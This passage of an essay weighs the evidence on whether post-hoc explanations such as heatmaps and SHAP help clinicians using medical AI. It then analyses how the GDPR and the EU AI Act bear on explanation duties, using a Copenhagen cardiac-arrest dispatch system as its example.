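*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) defends approximate explanations for their practical benefits. It argues that a simplified account can help people predict how a system will behave, just as idealised models help scientists. Human experts often misdescribe how they reached a judgement, and others rely on their explanations anyway.

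Their main medical evidence is an experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). The experiment had 113 American radiologists look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one. Everyone saw the model's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lesion images and healthy images that a radiologist judged correctly, was 79.1% without heatmaps and 83.8% with them, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

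The whole gain came from healthy images. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the published averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy images with heatmaps and 68% without, a difference of about four images out of 43.

Hatherley and colleagues quote Senoner's conclusion that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. This was true of factory workers inspecting circuit boards in a parallel experiment, but radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer wrong predictions than those without (50.8% against 57.7%), as Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) point out in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. The published rates imply that the model made only five mistakes on the 50 images, so the difference is about a third of an image per radiologist and may mean little.

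The heatmaps seem to have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept correct predictions, which they followed 82.1% of the time with heatmaps and 72.4% without. This fits Amann's hope in 2022 that explanations would make dispatchers more confident in the alerts, but it doesn't support the 2020 argument that explanations help doctors catch misclassified patients.

Jabbour and colleagues tested that argument by giving clinicians a deliberately biased model. They randomly assigned 457 American hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with or without image-based explanations, as The Hospitalist reported. Each clinician assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was around 73%, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An unbiased model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage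 points without explanations and 4.4 with them, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data*. The biased model made the clinicians significantly less accurate. Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

Explanations can also make automation bias worse. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge one experiment in which explanations sometimes increased the bias and another in which people and AI together performed worse with explanations than without, but they also cite research in which explanations reduced overreliance. They suggest making users wait or record their own judgement before seeing the system's advice. Amann and colleagues also cite evidence that people may miss more errors in a transparent model, possibly because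 they have too much information to process.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured an effect on decisions, 23 reported an improvement. But this count partly reflects the benefit of the AI itself. In one of the positive studies, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's predictions. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

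Only six of the studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one was mixed and one found no effect. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to discourage automatic agreement. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians went along with the model in 86% of the cases it had misclassified. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. Another team gave 45 emergency physicians predictions with heatmaps during real shifts, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 studies at high risk of bias, largely because so few clinicians took part.

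These clinical experiments all used images, so they don't test Cinà's claim that explanations work better for health records. In the 2026 study *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians each assessed ten lung-cancer patients, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. Their accuracy in predicting whether the disease would be controlled rose from 57% to 65%. But they received the prediction and the explanation together, so either could have produced the gain. The September 2026 editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends comparing people with and without explanations while keeping the predictions the same.

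Clinicians want explanations of individual predictions. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found this preference across 22 studies. Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, most of whom preferred SHAP to two alternatives. But people can like an explanation that does not improve their decisions, so these findings do not answer the critics.

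Language models can write out their reasons, and Holm suggests that text could help doctors interpret heatmaps. A model's fluent account of its reasons may still be inaccurate. The trials that Sánchez reviews are relevant but don't isolate the effect of written reasons. In one, physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic cases, against 74% for those without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Access to a system that could discuss its reasons was therefore not enough for doctors to benefit from its accuracy. In another trial, a model's wrong advice misled even physicians with training in AI.

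### Where Amann and her critics differ

By 2022, Amann and her co-authors agreed with the critics on more than the titles of their papers suggest.

| | Amann and colleagues (2022) | Ghassemi, Babic and their colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Is clinical validation necessary? | Yes, even for a system with explanations | Yes, in diverse populations and, for higher-risk devices, in trials |
| Should every system have to be explainable? | No, the need depends on the system | No |
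| Can a local explanation help with an individual patient? | Yes, if it is accurate, validated and easy to grasp | Current post-hoc methods are too unreliable |
| What is the status of a validated system without explanations? | It may be useful, but it may not truly support a decision | Doctors can rely on it, as they do on a validated drug |

The disagreement about individual patients is partly about facts. The critics could agree with Amann and colleagues that sound, validated explanations are worth adding, and still deny that current methods provide them. The evidence on saliency maps mostly supports the critics, because the maps have done little to help doctors recognise wrong outputs. For health records and transcribed calls, the question is still open.

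The two sides also differ on what to assume until there is better evidence. Amann and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that explanations will make a system easier to validate and accept, although they want developers to test the explanations too. Under the critics' argument, anyone who wants to add explanations must first show that they help. The experiments with wrong predictions support the critics' caution, since an untested explanation can leave errors in place or make them more persuasive. But waiting for proof can also lead to errors. If Senoner's radiologists had worked without heatmaps until someone proved their value, they would have wrongly reported lesions in about four more of the 43 healthy images.

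## Do the GDPR and the EU AI Act require medical AI to explain itself?

EU lawmakers regulated medical AI before researchers had settled whether explanations help doctors. Neither of the two most important laws contains a general duty to explain every output of a medical system. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to information about some automated decisions. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to make the outputs interpretable for users, and it gives some of the people affected a right to an explanation.

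### The legal claims in the 2020 paper

In 2020, Amann and colleagues discussed the law on informed consent, medical device approval, and liability. They saw a "strong need for explainability" in these areas, although no rule they cited expressly required it.

They wrote that the law allows the processing of personal health data only after the individual consents. This is wrong as a statement of EU law. Explicit consent is only one of ten grounds for using health data listed in Article 9(2) of the GDPR. Another covers diagnosis and treatment by professionals bound to secrecy, and a third covers emergencies in which the patient is physically unable to consent. The AI Act also lets developers use health data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, bases this permission on the GDPR's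 public-interest ground rather than on consent. A developer can therefore often train or test a model lawfully without asking each patient, so the case for explainability cannot depend on consent to data use.

Consent to treatment is a separate issue, governed mostly by national law. Amann and colleagues compare AI with an MRI scan, where patients don't need to know every detail but must be told the core principles and the risks. They think doctors should at least be able to explain what a system takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples. A doctor could explain all of this about a black-box model, so the argument supports giving patients general information about the system rather than reasons for each output.

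Others doubt that consent requires even that much. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* records the objection that patients have never needed to know how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits. It also records the reply that a doctor who can explain a diagnosis helps the patient accept it and treats her with more dignity. That is a good reason for doctors to want explanations, but it doesn't show that a court would reject consent given without one.

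Amann and colleagues found that the EU's Medical Device Regulation did not specifically require explainability for device approval, though they expected regulators to become more precise. They also cited an argument that contract and tort law would probably require explainability, since doctors may have to use certain tools to avoid malpractice claims, but they said the courts would decide.

The EU has since given developers a financial reason to avoid opacity. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that one is likely. A manufacturer that cannot explain an output may find it harder to rebut that presumption, but the directive does not require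 explainable systems.

### When the GDPR gives patients a right to information

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations that use personal data to tell people about certain automated decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later.

These duties refer to Article 22 decisions, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows such decisions only under certain conditions. If they use health data, the person must have given explicit consent or a law must permit them for reasons of substantial public interest. The three information articles apply "at least" to these decisions, and lawyers disagree about whether they apply to others.

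A clinical decision support system leaves the decision to a health worker, so Article 22 seems not to apply. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) made this less certain in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which would not reveal how it had weighted the applicant's data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

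The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The judges also wanted applicants to be able to get reasons from SCHUFA. If only the lender had made a decision, applicants could have asked only the lender, and lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. A hospital that buys a proprietary system may know just as little about how it calculates its results.

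In a second case, the CJEU set out what a person can demand when Article 22 applies. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

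The words "actually applied" create a problem for post-hoc explanations. If Rudin is right that such explanations can wrongly describe how a model reaches its outputs, a hospital that relied on one might fail the Court's test. The hospital could more safely rerun the model with one input changed and report, for example, what the model would have predicted for the invented stroke patient if she had a normal heart rhythm. This comparison is exact even for a black-box model, although, like SHAP, it doesn't show the effect of treatment.

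### Is a recommendation that doctors nearly always follow a decision?

Both rulings concern credit, and neither settles how Article 22 applies to a medical recommendation. The case for applying it is that a diagnostic score, like a credit score, is a probability about one person that someone else uses to make a decision. If doctors approved every recommendation without looking at the patient, their involvement would be a formality.

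But a doctor who carefully checks an accurate system will agree with it nearly every time, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that she draws strongly on it. Courts would need to know whether she had other evidence, whether she had the time and authority to disagree, and whether she would have decided differently without the system. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers recognised almost the same share of cardiac arrests with and without the alerts, so it would be hard to argue that they drew strongly on the alerts.

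The answer could be different for the kind of unexplained system that Amann and colleagues were prepared to accept in 2022, one that largely determines the decision. The more a system determines the decision, the stronger the case that it makes the decision itself, and the more likely Article 22 is to give the patient a right to information about its logic. A developer who leaves out explanations because people will simply follow the system may therefore make them legally necessary. An emergency service that used such a system would probably also need a specific law to permit it, because an unconscious patient cannot give explicit consent.

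### What the AI Act asks of developers

The AI Act places its main transparency duties on developers of high-risk AI systems. Article 13 requires them to ensure that organisations using these systems, such as hospitals, can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Developers must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, tested accuracy and foreseeable risks. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output.

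Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. Developers must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Developers can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the hospital to take, or both.

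Article 15 also requires the system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life, but it does not prescribe randomised trials. The Medical Device Regulation separately requires a clinical evaluation for medical devices, but this need not include a randomised trial either.

Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, read the Act as requiring medical decision support either to be explainable from the start or to use post-hoc explanations. Recital 72, part of the Act's introductory text, gives this reading some support because it states that users should be able to understand how a high-risk system works. Courts can use a recital to interpret the articles, but not to create a duty that the articles do not contain.

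The articles' wording fits a looser reading better. "Where applicable" suggests that developers must describe any explanation functions a system has, rather than add them to every system. Article 14 similarly mentions the "available" interpretation tools only as an example. The engineering guide *Transparency and Provision of Information*, from the aai-institute, lists explainability techniques among the practices that can help developers comply with Article 13.

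The Copenhagen developers might be able to comply with Article 13 without explaining any alert. They could tell dispatchers how often the system's alerts are right, how many cardiac arrests it misses and what to ask the caller after an alert. Dispatchers could then interpret an alert and use it appropriately without knowing what triggered it. A regulator might ask for more from a system such as a stroke calculator, whose users have no quick way to check the output. Article 13 allows this because it requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" rather than one fixed method.

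### Why the legal route matters

A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. One is through Annex I of the AI Act, which lists EU product laws, including the Medical Device Regulation. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI must be a product regulated by one of these laws or a safety component of one, and the product must require assessment by an independent body. Under the device rules, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs such an assessment, so most clinical decision support systems qualify as high-risk this way.

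Annex III instead lists particular uses of AI, including evaluating and classifying emergency calls, setting priorities for sending ambulances, and triaging emergency patients.

| | Annex I: regulated products | Annex III: listed uses |
|---|---|---|
| Medical example | Stroke-risk software that needs independent assessment | Software that classifies emergency calls |
| Articles 13 to 15 apply from | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
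| Does Article 86 give affected people a right to an explanation? | No | Yes, for certain decisions |

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" when it bases a decision about her on the output of an Annex III system. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she believes that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help.

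Article 86 entitles the patient to an explanation of the decision, which requires less than explaining the model. An emergency service might tell her that the system raised no alert and that the dispatcher, relying on this and on the caller's answers, sent an ambulance without lights and sirens. It might be able to do this without identifying the words that influenced the model. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that the GDPR's right to an explanation comes first.

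The two laws leave a gap in ordinary medical care. Suppose a doctor uses stroke-risk software, weighs its prediction and decides on a treatment. The patient has no right to an explanation under Article 86, because the software is high-risk only under Annex I. She doesn't clearly have one under the GDPR either, because the doctor made the decision. She may have rights under national law on medical consent. But the two EU laws do little for the patient in the 2020 paper, who learns that an opaque system influenced her care and asks for an explanation.

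### Classifying the cardiac-arrest system

The Copenhagen system closely fits the wording of Annex III because it evaluates emergency calls. One high-risk example in the European Commission's draft guidelines is an assistant that transcribes a call in real time, compares it with data from earlier calls and checks for signs of a life-threatening emergency. Software that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords does not count as high-risk. Separating the network that transcribes the call from the model that estimates the risk would not exempt the Copenhagen system, because the Commission would assess the two as one system.

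The dispatcher's final say does not affect how the AI Act classifies the system, because the Commission looks at the system's intended purpose and states that human involvement does not change it. Developers can claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as preparing information for a person to assess, but the Commission counts even a tool that only alerts staff to urgent calls waiting in a queue as high-risk. Amann and colleagues thought the division of roles between human and machine was central to the need for explanations. It largely determines whether a patient has a right to an explanation under the GDPR, but has little effect on classification under the AI Act.

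The system may also be a medical device, depending on what its manufacturer intends it to do. If it is marketed for detecting cardiac arrest in a particular patient, it has a medical purpose that resembles diagnosis. The case for calling it a medical device is weaker if it only sorts calls by urgency. If it qualifies as a device and needs independent assessment, it would also be high-risk under Annex I.

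The 2026 amendment partly deals with this overlap. A developer whose system falls under both annexes follows the assessment procedure in the device rules. The amendment does not expressly settle which starting date applies, and it does not mention the right to an explanation. On a plain reading, the patient would keep that right, because Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and makes no exception for those that are also devices.

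The Act generally exempts systems already in use before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. But for systems intended for public authorities, developers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Copenhagen's public emergency service introduced its tool in 2020, so if it keeps the tool unchanged, its deadline is probably 2030.

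### The 2026 delay and the rules for devices

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. Parliament and the Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, which may be why sources give different adoption dates. The amending regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

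The amendment postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86, which, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A patient who invoked Article 86 today would have to rely on a category whose defining rules do not yet apply, so the right may have little practical effect before December 2027.

Medical devices remain subject to the Act's high-risk requirements. Lawmakers moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly, but left medical devices in Section A. They also told the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where device rules already offer equivalent protection. In those cases, the Commission may limit the AI Act's requirements, including Articles 13 to 15. Device manufacturers must already provide instructions for use, so the Commission might treat part of Article 13 as a duplicate.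 It would be harder to treat the duty to make outputs interpretable as a duplicate if the device rules contain no equivalent.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that may bring a larger change. It would move medical devices to Section B. Parliament and the Council had not adopted that change when they passed the July amendment. If they adopt it, Articles 13 and 14 will no longer apply directly to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. How much these systems must reveal would then depend on what the Commission wrote into the device rules.

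### Whose view does the law come closest to?

The AI Act comes closest to the case-by-case view that Amann and colleagues took in 2022. Like their paper, it makes safeguards depend on technical feasibility, risk and context of use, and it does not impose the general duty to explain that the paper warned against. But every high-risk system must meet the same basic transparency requirements, however its users work. Articles 13 and 14 also do not expressly require testing whether an explanation is accurate or helps the user, though Amann and colleagues considered such testing essential.

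Under the Act, a developer with excellent trial results must still give users the means to interpret and override the output. Ghassemi, Babic and their colleagues may still be able to accept these rules, since a validated black-box model with good instructions could probably meet them. They might even object that the Act requires too little clinical evidence, because developers do not have to show under Article 15 that patients do better.

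Technical standards could still move the law closer to Freyer's reading in practice. A developer who follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. If European standards bodies decide that an interpretable output needs a local explanation, many developers will probably add one, even though the Act lets them comply in other ways.
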